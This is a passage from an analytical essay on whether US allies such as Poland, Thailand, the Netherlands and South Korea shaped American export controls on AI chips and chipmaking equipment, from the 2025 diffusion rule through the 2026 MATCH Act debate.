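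If every shared victory counts as partly the ally's, though, no evidence could count against allied influence. The most useful test is a case in which the ally and its American backers wanted slightly different things. Suppose Nvidia wants a chip rule dropped for everyone, while Portugal asks only for its own exemption. If Washington drops the rule, both get what they want, and Nvidia's lobbying may explain the whole decision. Nvidia's lobbying would explain much less if Washington kept the rule and exempted only Portugal.

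## Whether allied objections ended the tiered chip rule

In January 2025 the diffusion rule put Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states in a lower category than Germany or Japan. The governments in the lower category asked for better treatment, while much of the American chip industry wanted the whole rule repealed. In May a new administration dropped it. The lower-ranked allies got all they had asked for, but it is much less clear that their requests influenced the decision.

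### How the rule sorted countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule on January 13, 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any buyer in any country, including close allies, and then exempted some buyers. BIS reasoned that exporting advanced models, or the means to make them, always carries some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is vetted and the country is an ally with strong export controls.

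The exemptions and review policies produced three groups of countries:

- The favoured group had 18 members: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy chips without a licence and in any quantity.
- The capped group had more than 120 countries, by the count of the investment writer Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. Buyers there needed licences for large orders, and BIS would approve only so much computing power per country.
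- The barred group consisted of China, Macau and the other places under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. BIS would normally refuse these applications.

The favoured group didn't match the list of American allies. It included Ireland and Taiwan, which have no defence treaty with the US. The capped group included 19 of America's 31 NATO allies, as well as Thailand and the Philippines, which also have US defence treaties. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group.

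Eligibility for an exemption depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it built its data centre. A Polish company that built a data centre in Germany would not have qualified for Germany's exemption, because Poland was a capped country. This was arguably worse for the EU than the cap itself, because the EU tries to run a single market.

### What the cap allowed

BIS measured computing power in total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its rating is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

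Each capped country could receive 790 million units in total over the three years from 2025 to 2027. In H100s, that comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

This is where most accounts of the rule got their figure of 50,000 chips per country. Because the cap limited computing power, it allowed fewer of the newer chips. Nvidia's B200 is rated at about 36,000, so a country that bought only B200s would have reached its limit at about 22,000 chips.

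A government could double its cap, to roughly 100,000 H100s, by signing an agreement aligning its export controls, technology security and energy policy with Washington's. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s needed no licence and didn't count towards the cap. Companies that accepted American security terms could also build larger sites outside the cap.

Fifty thousand H100s would make a small data centre by current standards. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so the full allowance would need around 64 megawatts. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at an estimated 946 megawatts. That is about 15 times as much power, and the difference in computing power is probably larger because newer chips do more work per watt.

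Most capped governments, though, owned far fewer than the 50,000 chips the cap allowed. Switzerland's national supercomputer, Alps, has fewer than 11,000 Nvidia processors. The cap would have hurt mainly governments with bigger plans. In February 2025 the European Commission announced funding for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and a capped member state could not have hosted one under its ordinary allowance.

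### The limits on model weights

The same rule introduced an export control on model weights. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. Models with openly published weights were exempt, and BIS did not intend to control closed models weaker than the best open ones.

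BIS wanted developers to store the weights of the most advanced American models abroad only under strict security. It also wanted the clusters that train such models to be located where the risk of diversion was comparatively low. The rule would have affected where developers could train and keep their best models, so it dealt with frontier AI more directly than earlier chip controls did.

The rule's control on model weights could also have applied to foreign developers. BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights, similar to the one for chips, that could bring a model under American law if a developer trained it abroad on controlled chips. A laboratory in Zurich or Warsaw that trained a large enough closed model might have needed American permission to send its own weights to another country.

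### What the objectors asked for

On the day BIS issued the rule, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, its trade commissioner, issued a joint statement objecting to the limits on some member states. They wanted the EU to be able to buy advanced chips without restriction, and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They said they had already shared their concerns with the Biden administration and looked forward to working with the next administration.

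Individual governments wanted to move up a category. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, objected publicly, and Warsaw hoped for a change under the incoming Trump administration. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Portugal also wanted their limits lifted. These countries had a good case as allies. Poland spends a larger share of its national income on defence than any other NATO member, and it was hard to explain to Polish voters why Washington would let Ireland buy more chips.

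Switzerland wanted the same free access for its companies and universities, but it could not appeal to NATO or rely on the Commission. Israel and India, which both work closely with Washington on defence, were also in the capped group. DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels association that represents technology companies, opposed splitting the single market between favoured and capped members.

BIS could have met all of these requests without abolishing the rule, by adding countries to the favoured list and keeping the controls on everyone else.

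American companies mostly asked for more. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, complained that the government had rushed out a major change days before a presidential transition without proper consultation. It had wanted the next administration to decide. Nvidia called the rule "misguided" and praised the approach of Trump's first term. Oracle, which rents out computing power from data centres around the world, had attacked the draft before BIS issued it.

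Microsoft took a position closer to the allies'. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, urged the new administration to remove the numerical limits on second-tier countries but keep the security standards for data centres. He named Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India among the friends of the United States in that tier, and warned that such countries might turn to Chinese suppliers.

The largest chip seller opposed the rule, but another American company, the frontier developer Anthropic, supported it in comments filed in April 2025. Anthropic wanted BIS to tighten part of the rule by lowering the number of chips a buyer could get without a licence. But it also proposed letting capped countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements between governments.

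### How the rule ended

Ending the rule took eighteen months. BIS had made it effective on January 13, 2025, but gave exporters until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 7, a Commerce Department spokesperson said the department would replace it with something much simpler. On May 13, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS promised that day to publish a formal notice of rescission, tell its enforcement staff to ignore the rule in the meantime, and issue a replacement at a later date.

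The announcement didn't formally repeal the rule. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the head of the Government Accountability Office to decide whether the May press release counted as a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If it did, Congress could use its special procedure for overturning new rules.

Companies also had to work out which requirements still applied. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to keep applying for licences when the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in China or another embargoed country. That requirement was older than the diffusion rule, so the promise not to enforce the rule did not cover it.

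The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally ended the diffusion rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that it filed for public inspection on November 16, 2026, and published on November 19. In it, BIS confirms that it announced the rescission in May 2025 and never enforced the diffusion rule. BIS gives the same account on its website and says the new rule formalises the earlier announcement.

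BIS kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which Morrison Foerster notes still applies to destinations worldwide. The country caps and the favoured list are gone, but Washington could restrict Poland's purchases again just by writing a new licence requirement.

### Why the administration dropped the rule

The Commission raised its concerns with Biden's officials, who issued the rule anyway. Four months later, Trump's officials dropped it. The Commission's request and arguments had hardly changed, so the change of president is the more obvious explanation.

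This also fits poorly with Spindel's theory of loyalty coercion. Biden's concern for America's reputation should have made him more responsive than Trump to complaints of unfair treatment, yet the Biden administration ranked the allies and the Trump administration stopped doing so.

The change of president can't fully explain the rule's end either. Biden officials reportedly consulted Trump's incoming team about the rule, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025), a legal website. Trump could have suspended it in his first week, but he left it in place until May. In late April his officials were reportedly considering replacing the tiers with agreements negotiated country by country, which would have given Washington more leverage over allies subject to the rule's caps.

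The timing is evidence against formal comments having caused the rescission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it on May 13, two days before the May 15 deadline for comments. The docket had 67 comments by the time the period closed (BIS, 2025). However, governments and large companies had other ways to reach officials.

Nvidia had the most money at stake, since the caps limited what it could sell to most countries. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House on January 31. The company also had support in Congress, where a group of Republican senators asked the Commerce Department in April to withdraw the rule. But Nvidia didn't always get its way. That same month, the administration began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and the company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion as a result.

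The two decisions together suggest that Nvidia succeeded when it wanted what the administration already wanted. In spring 2025, officials were still willing to restrict sales to China but saw sales to friendly countries as a way to spread American technology. Kharon, a company that researches trade and security risks, drew a similar conclusion from the guidance BIS issued alongside the announcement, which focused on China's access to chips.

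The Gulf deals gave the White House another reason to drop the rule. Trump arrived in Riyadh on the day BIS announced the rescission, and that week his administration reached a preliminary agreement that would reportedly let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. That is ten times what the cap would ordinarily have allowed the country over three years. The Commerce Department had said a week earlier that it would replace the rule, so the signings can't have caused the decision. But the talks were already under way, and it would have been odd to negotiate such a deal while preparing to enforce the cap.

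The best evidence for allied influence is in the reasons BIS gave for ending the rule. In its May 2025 announcement, BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies, held back innovation, and damaged diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The last of these was the capped allies' complaint, and BIS didn't have to mention it.

The agency's diplomatic explanation deserves some weight, but not much. An agency that is about to do what a large company wants has good reason to cite diplomacy as well. The "dozens of countries" must also include many that are not allies, so officials may have been thinking of complaints from Saudi Arabia as much as from Poland. Morrison Foerster writes that the decision came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, which is accurate but doesn't establish whose protests influenced it.

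Allied complaints may have had more effect through American companies. When Smith listed the countries the rule had offended, he turned their grievance into an argument about lost American sales, which was more likely to interest this administration. This resembles the cross-border coalitions that Risse-Kappen found in the Cold War. But Microsoft could have made the same argument from its own sales figures, and would have had reason to even if Poland had not complained.

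The allies' objections look less influential given which countries gained. Most of the allied objectors wanted countries added to the favoured group, which would have been a small change, but BIS added none between January and May. When relief came, it came to every capped country at once, including those that weren't allies or hadn't complained. The 18 favoured countries lost an advantage, since Britain and Japan no longer had better access than their neighbours. If Washington had been trying to please its closest allies, it would more likely have added to the list.

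The rule would probably have ended without the allies' objections, because the new president disliked his predecessor's rules, the industry had a great deal to lose, and a set of Gulf deals did not fit under the caps. The objections made ending it easier to justify. An official's account of the decision could still show that they mattered more, for instance if the prospect of a dispute with the EU settled an argument between agencies.

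The European allies have so far kept what they gained. The November 2026 rule imposed no new country-wide licence requirement on Poland, Portugal, the Baltic states or Switzerland. This is limited evidence that the gains will last, because the same president was in office throughout and Washington had found no new reason to restrict these countries. Some other countries in the old capped group did less well.

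### The five countries in the November 2026 rule

The five countries on the new rule's licence list (Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil) had all been in the capped group. BIS says they present a higher than normal risk of diversion. They again face special restrictions, though without a fixed national limit.

The concern was that Chinese companies could rent time in foreign data centres on the best American chips, which they could not legally buy without a licence. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that while Commerce delayed its replacement rule, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data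 centres that Chinese AI companies used.

American politics explains the timing better than anything an ally did. Commerce was under pressure over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. Trump was also about to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and Reuters says he often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings.

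Even a well-connected ally might have lobbied the wrong people. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, and a foreign trade ministry would not normally approach either about a chip licence.

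The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The Secretary can therefore list a country without consulting the State Department, the agency that allied embassies know best. Commerce also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions or a lower status for the country in the export control system.

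### What Thailand's treaty was worth

Thailand is the hardest of the five to explain if alliances protect countries from export controls. It has been a treaty ally since the Manila Pact of 1954, and in 1962 Washington confirmed that its obligation to defend Thailand did not depend on the agreement of the pact's other members. Thailand is also a "major non-NATO ally", a legal status that makes it easier to buy American weapons. Brazil has that status too, and belongs to the Rio Treaty of 1947, a defence pact between the United States and much of Latin America, although few people would call it a close ally.

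In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. The Thai government then had sixteen months to make its case, but Thailand was still on the list at the end of that period.

The Manila Pact commits its members to act against armed attack but gives Thailand no claim to American technology. The same is true of NATO's treaty, so Poland has no stronger legal claim. But Washington judges the risk that chips will reach China differently for the two countries. Southeast Asia, unlike Poland, is a major location for data centres with Chinese customers.

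Thailand is also a weaker test than Japan or Britain. It has bought Chinese tanks and ordered a Chinese submarine, and its relations with Washington cooled after the 2014 military coup. On Spindel's account, complaints from an ally with that record are unlikely to carry much weight. The Philippines, a treaty ally since 1951 whose government has moved closer to Washington, was in the capped group in 2025 but isn't on the new list. The Thai case shows that a treaty alone doesn't protect a country, but it doesn't show whether a close ally with the same diversion problem would have been treated the same way.

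American-owned buyers were better protected than Thai ones, even though Thailand has a defence treaty with the United States. Because of the exemption for American-owned buyers, Amazon can bring advanced chips to its data centres in Bangkok without a licence if the exporter reports the sales, while a Thai competitor there has to apply for one. A Japanese company that wants to build in Bangkok also has to apply, even though Japan was on the favoured list in 2025. Gayed, who approves of the change, tells investors that the rule explicitly favours American companies over foreign ones.

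## What allies gained by controlling chipmaking equipment

Poland, Portugal and Thailand had little that the American chip industry would badly miss, unlike the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Washington needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation to keep advanced chipmaking tools out of China. If controlling essential equipment gets an ally more than good standing does, the evidence should be in the bargaining over these tools since 2018.

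### Two kinds of ultraviolet light

The finest lines a lithography machine can print depend on the wavelength of its light and on its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. Engineers write the relation like this:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The factor k₁ stands for everything else in the process. It can't fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, and 0.3 is a fair value for a well-run factory.

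Immersion DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and keep a film of water between the lens and the silicon, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Standard EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, with a numerical aperture of 0.33. At the same k₁:

- Immersion DUV: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres
- EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres

A factory without EUV can still make fine patterns by splitting a dense layer into several sparser ones and printing them in turn. Each exposure has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, a property called overlay. Extra exposures take time, cost money and ruin more chips, but SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, used this method on immersion machines to make the 7-nanometre processor in a Huawei phone that went on sale in 2023. (The 7 is the name of a generation, not a measurement.) Washington and The Hague settled the question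 of EUV fairly early and have since argued mostly about the older immersion machines.

ASML's dominance in EUV is hard to challenge because a rival would have to reproduce technology that comes from many other firms. An EUV machine makes its light by hitting tiny drops of tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. Two German firms, Trumpf and Zeiss, supply the lasers and the mirrors. Much of the light source comes from San Diego, where ASML bought the American company Cymer in 2013. The San Diego operation also gives the United States some legal control over machines that ASML assembles in the Netherlands.

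### The EUV machine that never shipped

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and American officials looked for a way to block the sale themselves. American law covered a foreign-made machine bound for China only if controlled American content made up more than 25% of its value. Reuters reported in January 2020 that an audit had found ASML's machine to be below that threshold.

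So Washington had to persuade the Dutch. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, officials gave him an intelligence report on what could follow if China acquired the technology. His government let the licence lapse. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, an analysis from the Milan policy institute IEP Bocconi, notes that the Americans cited national security.

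Washington got the ban it wanted on EUV sales to China. The Netherlands kept formal authority over its own exports, and ASML kept its Chinese customers for everything else. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, now considers the ban the most important chokepoint in the technology contest. In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026), he credits it with setting China back at least seven years. His figure isn't neutral, because he is arguing for tighter controls, but few people on either side doubt that losing EUV hurt Chinese chipmakers a great deal.

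Controlling a chokepoint gave the Netherlands the power to refuse Washington, and its bargaining position was never stronger than in 2019, because Washington had found no legal way to act alone. Yet the Netherlands chose not to refuse, and nothing on the public record shows that it got anything in return. One reason may be that a lost Chinese order cost ASML little, since chipmakers elsewhere were waiting for every EUV machine it could build. The Dutch may also have agreed with the American assessment, which would have left less to bargain over.

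### The understanding of 2023

The October 2022 controls barred American toolmakers from supplying Chinese factories that made advanced chips. These were logic chips of roughly the 14- or 16-nanometre generation and below, and memory chips of comparable generations. Washington then wanted the Netherlands and Japan to impose similar limits on their own toolmakers.

Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, told parliament that the Netherlands would make its own decision on ASML's sales and had economic interests as well as security to defend, the South China Morning Post reported. The three governments reached an understanding by the end of January 2023 but never published it, so its terms have to be inferred from the rules the two allies adopted afterward.

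In July 2023, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. A Dutch rule took effect in September, covering ASML's better immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i upward. Neither rule named China, but in practice Japanese firms needed individual approval to sell there, which they didn't need for some 40 friendlier places.

The Netherlands left a good deal out of its controls. Two slightly older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, did not need Dutch licenses, and ASML could keep servicing machines it had already sold. The delay of several months before some of its products were banned was also worth a lot of money to the company. Chinese customers bought heavily during that time and accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2023.

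The part that concerned the older models didn't last. In October 2023 Washington applied American law to any NXT:1970i or NXT:1980i bound for an advanced Chinese factory, however little American content it contained. Several Dutch parties complained that the United States had changed the rules on its own, and Schreinemacher promised to raise the matter with the EU, according to Techzine's *Dutch government to question ASML export restrictions in Brussels*.

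The American rule exempted machines that the exporting country controlled itself. In September 2024 the Dutch government added the two models to its own list, and ASML went back to applying to The Hague instead of Washington for licences. The Netherlands had regained its authority, but only by controlling machines it had chosen not to control a year earlier.

### Who escaped the rule of December 2024

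Washington made the same trade on a larger scale in December 2024. It wanted to stop toolmakers anywhere in the world from supplying a list of Chinese factories, so it widened its foreign direct product rule to cover their machines. It exempted more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and most of Europe, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

South Korea was in the second group despite having had a defence treaty with the United States since 1953. It also makes chipmaking tools, though less important ones than ASML's, and had not adopted export controls like the Dutch and Japanese ones. Singapore and Malaysia, which have no such treaty, were in the same group. The grouping therefore followed national export controls much more closely than alliances.

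The exemption is still some of the better evidence that allies can influence American policy, because Washington gave the Dutch and Japanese governments what they wanted against the interest of a large American industry. American toolmakers had complained since 2022 that foreign competitors were picking up sales they had to refuse, and they would have gained from a rule that bound everyone. On the diffusion rule, by contrast, allies and Nvidia lobbied on the same side.

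How much the exemption shows about allied leverage depends on what the Netherlands and Japan conceded for it. Both had already adopted controls close to the American ones, so Washington may have exempted them because applying its own controls was unnecessary. But the Dutch rules were looser than the American ones, particularly on servicing and older machines, and Washington accepted them anyway. The two countries seem to have gained some leeway to stop short of full compliance because they controlled chipmaking equipment.

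### South Korea's factories in China

South Korea's main problem was its chipmakers' plants in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. These plants produce a large share of each company's output and need a constant supply of tools and parts, many of them American. Read literally, the October 2022 US export controls could have cut off that supply.

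Washington wanted to hold back Chinese chipmakers without causing a worldwide memory shortage, so within days it gave both companies permission to keep supplying their plants for a year. In October 2023 it made the permission indefinite by putting the plants on a list of approved sites. The companies still couldn't install EUV machines there. Seoul kept the plants running and, unlike The Hague and Tokyo, didn't adopt matching controls on its own toolmakers.

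Washington decided to withdraw the indefinite permission after less than two years. On August 29, 2025, BIS announced that it would take the plants off the list. President Lee Jae Myung had met Trump at the White House four days earlier, and that summer South Korea had promised to invest $350 billion in the United States. BIS said it was closing a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage. It planned to license what the plants needed to keep operating, but nothing that would expand or upgrade them.

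Shortly before the old permission expired at the end of the year, Washington replaced it with annual licences for 2026. This was a much weaker concession, because companies plan memory plants many years ahead, and Samsung and SK Hynix now had to ask each year for permission to supply factories they had already built. Washington also gained something it could withhold in every later negotiation with Seoul.

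The change doesn't necessarily mean that South Korea mattered less to Washington than before, since American policy was unstable for American firms too. In the same year, Nvidia lost and then regained the right to sell its H20 chip in China. The plants also kept running, probably because a memory shortage would still have hurt American buyers and the plants still bought tools from American firms. Seoul's requests may have made the new arrangement more generous, but Washington would have had reason to do something similar even if it had no interest in Korean opinion.

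### The American complaint about allied controls

By 2026, members of Congress were objecting to the differences that Washington had accepted two years earlier. On April 2, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, announced a bill to remove those differences, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill targets machines that China can't build and has to buy from the United States or its partners, according to Ricketts's office in *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026).

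In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a release from Michael Baumgartner's office, Ricketts says Beijing can easily evade controls aimed at named Chinese companies by buying through front companies. He also says American restrictions are stricter than those of close allies, which "puts American companies last". The Vandenberg Coalition, an American foreign policy group, adds in *STATEMENT* that the machines Dutch and Japanese firms sell and service in China contain advanced American technology.

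In April Moolenaar wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio about reports that ASML planned to start shipping an immersion model called the NXT:1965i to China by the end of 2026. It is less capable than the NXT:1980i, and Dutch rules treat it more leniently. Moolenaar wanted the two treated alike at every Chinese factory. He argued that the new shipments would otherwise speed up China's production of AI chips. His worry is reasonable, given what SMIC has done with multiple exposures on immersion machines.

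The American sponsors are right that the two systems differ. The Dutch government explained its approach on May 12 in written answers published in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), the record of the Dutch lower house. Under EU law, its controls apply to all countries alike, officials judge each application on its merits, and an export control "is not an export ban". The sponsors want officials to refuse by default whenever the destination is China. Greater diligence by Dutch licensing officers would not close that gap, because the policies themselves differ.

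The sponsors object to sales that European rules allow, so one European defence of those rules does not address their complaint. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reports that Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, has defended the EU's controls as effective and said there is "no leakage". He may well be right that few machines reach China in breach of the rules.

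ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster, according to a Politico report cited in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). ASML has a commercial interest in making this argument, but a Chinese factory that can't buy Dutch machines does have more reason to buy and improve Chinese ones. The sponsors can reply that China is trying to replace ASML regardless, and that every year without ASML's machines slows Chinese chipmaking. The disagreement is mainly about how quickly China could learn to build a good immersion machine, and neither side has offered much evidence on that.

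European critics also doubt that American companies have fared worst. IEP Bocconi argues that ASML has had to bear most of the cost of American policy while US firms keep selling to China. American toolmakers do still sell there, but mostly equipment for older generations of chips. Which country's firms have lost more depends largely on the product and the year.

### What the MATCH Act would require

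The bill exists in more than one version. Representative Michael Baumgartner, its Republican sponsor in the House, offered a full replacement text in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It sets this timetable from the day the act becomes law:

1. American diplomats start work at once. They ask every allied country that makes the machines to adopt controls as strict as the American ones.
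2. Within 90 days, the Commerce and State departments list the machines and the Chinese factories that matter most.
3. By day 120, they tell Congress how the talks are going and what further incentives the allies might need.
4. By day 240, they either certify that all the allies have complied or name those that haven't.
5. Commerce must then extend American controls to the machines of any country on that list.

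Commerce can postpone the day-240 deadline once, by up to 60 days, if three other departments agree and the ally is already taking steps that Washington can verify. The Senate version gives allies only 150 days, according to its sponsors. The extra 90 days could be a small concession to allied governments or could just as easily reflect the time American agencies would need to write the rules, and no public evidence shows which.

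To satisfy Washington, an ally would have to presume against any sale of the listed machines to anywhere in China, except to existing foreign-owned plants, and require licences for servicing. The House text defines servicing broadly, to include software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. The listed machines would include all immersion DUV lithography, as van Gerven (2026) also reports in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*.

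The servicing clause could matter as much as the sales ban, because a ban on new sales would leave the many immersion machines China already has running. Lithography machines need regular calibration and spare parts, so a factory that loses the manufacturer's support will probably produce less over time. A Dutch member of parliament asked whether a servicing ban would force ASML to break its contracts. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma replied that companies might be unable to maintain machines they had already delivered, depending on how Washington wrote the detailed rules.

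If an ally refused, Commerce would have several ways to control that country's machines. The House text would bring a foreign machine under American law if it contained any controlled American content, or even a chip made with American tools. It would require Commerce to consider removing allies' existing exemptions, which would put the December 2024 arrangement at risk. Commerce could also restrict the supply of essential components. The text gives DUV light sources as an example of a possible chokepoint, and ASML makes its own in San Diego.

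ASML's chokepoint therefore depends on one that the United States controls. The Netherlands could in theory respond by withholding EUV machines, but these go to TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron, ASML's most important customers. Threatening to cut them off would hurt the Dutch economy first. Farrell and Newman expected states that each control a hub to coordinate before using it as a weapon. The MATCH Act would let the United States, which has the stronger legal reach, go ahead if coordination failed.

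An ally that complied could conditionally regain its licensing authority. If American officials decided that the ally had weakened its controls, including in how it handled individual applications, they would have 60 days to reimpose their own. Dutch officials would still issue the licences, but American officials would check whether they were refusing enough of them.

The House text is more favorable to South Korea. It exempts existing foreign-owned plants in China from the new controls, so Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories there would not be affected. Korean lobbying would explain that exemption, but American concern about memory supply would explain it equally well. Either way, South Korea may get more of what it wants from the bill than the Netherlands, even though the Netherlands makes irreplaceable lithography machines and South Korea does not.

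The direct cost to ASML is smaller than the most common figure suggests. China provided 33% of the company's revenue in 2025, but ASML had already expected that share to fall to about 20% in 2026. In early December JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% because it expected Chinese demand for the company's less advanced tools to disappear under the bill (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). That would be a serious loss for the largest company in the Netherlands, but it would not threaten the company's existence.

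CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names Japan's Nikon and Canon as targets alongside ASML, and questions both the bill's breadth and its approach to diplomacy. An ally has less room to offer a compromise when it negotiates under a deadline with a penalty already written into law.

### The Dutch campaign

ASML acted first, apparently lobbying on the bill before its sponsors announced it. The lobbying report that its American arm signed on April 17 would normally cover January to March. The report lists the bill under trade, manufacturing and science, alongside the American law that subsidises chip factories. ASML wants several things from Congress, some of which depend on good relations with the same members.

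The Dutch prime minister, the foreign minister and Sjoerdsma joined the king and queen on a visit to the United States in the spring and used it to tell the Americans that the bill could hurt chip companies' sales and market position. By May the Dutch government had also raised objections with members of Congress and the administration, mainly about the bill's reach beyond American borders.

*Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*, by Sterling and Alper for Reuters, reports that Sjoerdsma met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and several lawmakers on June 23. Sjoerdsma said the Netherlands and the United States shared the goal of keeping sensitive technology out of dangerous hands, but warned against "cooperation by force". He told Bloomberg that it was "exceptional" for him to take such concerns to Congress, according to The Star.

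On the same trip he signed the declaration that brought the Netherlands into Pax Silica. Darroch reports that the Dutch government hoped this would reassure Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions. Reuters called Dutch membership an important win for American technology diplomacy. But the State Department, which runs Pax Silica, doesn't control what Congress puts in a bill. According to Rocco's account for an advocacy group, *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, the Senate's planned amendments to the annual defence bill included the MATCH Act and two other chip bills.

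In September, Prime Minister Rob Jetten was still confident of a compromise with Trump, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026). A president who dislikes a bill can threaten a veto or offer Congress a negotiated arrangement instead. Both are harder once the measure is part of the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades and which a president needs.

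In November, press reports linked Nvidia's Jensen Huang to a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. The affair strengthened support in Congress for every bill that would limit China's access to chip technology, even though it had nothing to do with ASML. Sjoerdsma said that month that his talks with the Americans were going well, but his ministry told Politico more bluntly that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc.

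On November 30 the Dutch took the dispute to a meeting of EU trade ministers. Šefčovič told reporters afterward that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's summary of a Politico report, lists Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden as backing the Dutch. Several ministers raised the bill with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Germany had a commercial interest, since Zeiss and Trumpf would lose business if ASML did.

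European support lets the Dutch retaliate across a large market, which they cannot do alone. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reports that the Commission was already considering retaliation. A 2023 EU law allows the bloc to answer economic coercion with trade restrictions, but member states must first agree that coercion has occurred. France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, sounded less ready to retaliate, saying that ministers were worried and would see what Congress decided.

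Jetten went to Paris two days later and criticised the bill again, this time beside Emmanuel Macron. The Hague Insider quoted his verdict in its headline, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026). By the end of that week he had announced his appeal to Congress, and Sjoerdsma was preparing to cut short a trip to the Gulf to return to Washington for talks on December 9 and 10.

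### Where the bill stands

The campaign appeared to be failing in the first week of December. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to attach three export control bills to the defence bill. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks, in remarks his office released on December 6, said the package included Ricketts's legislation.

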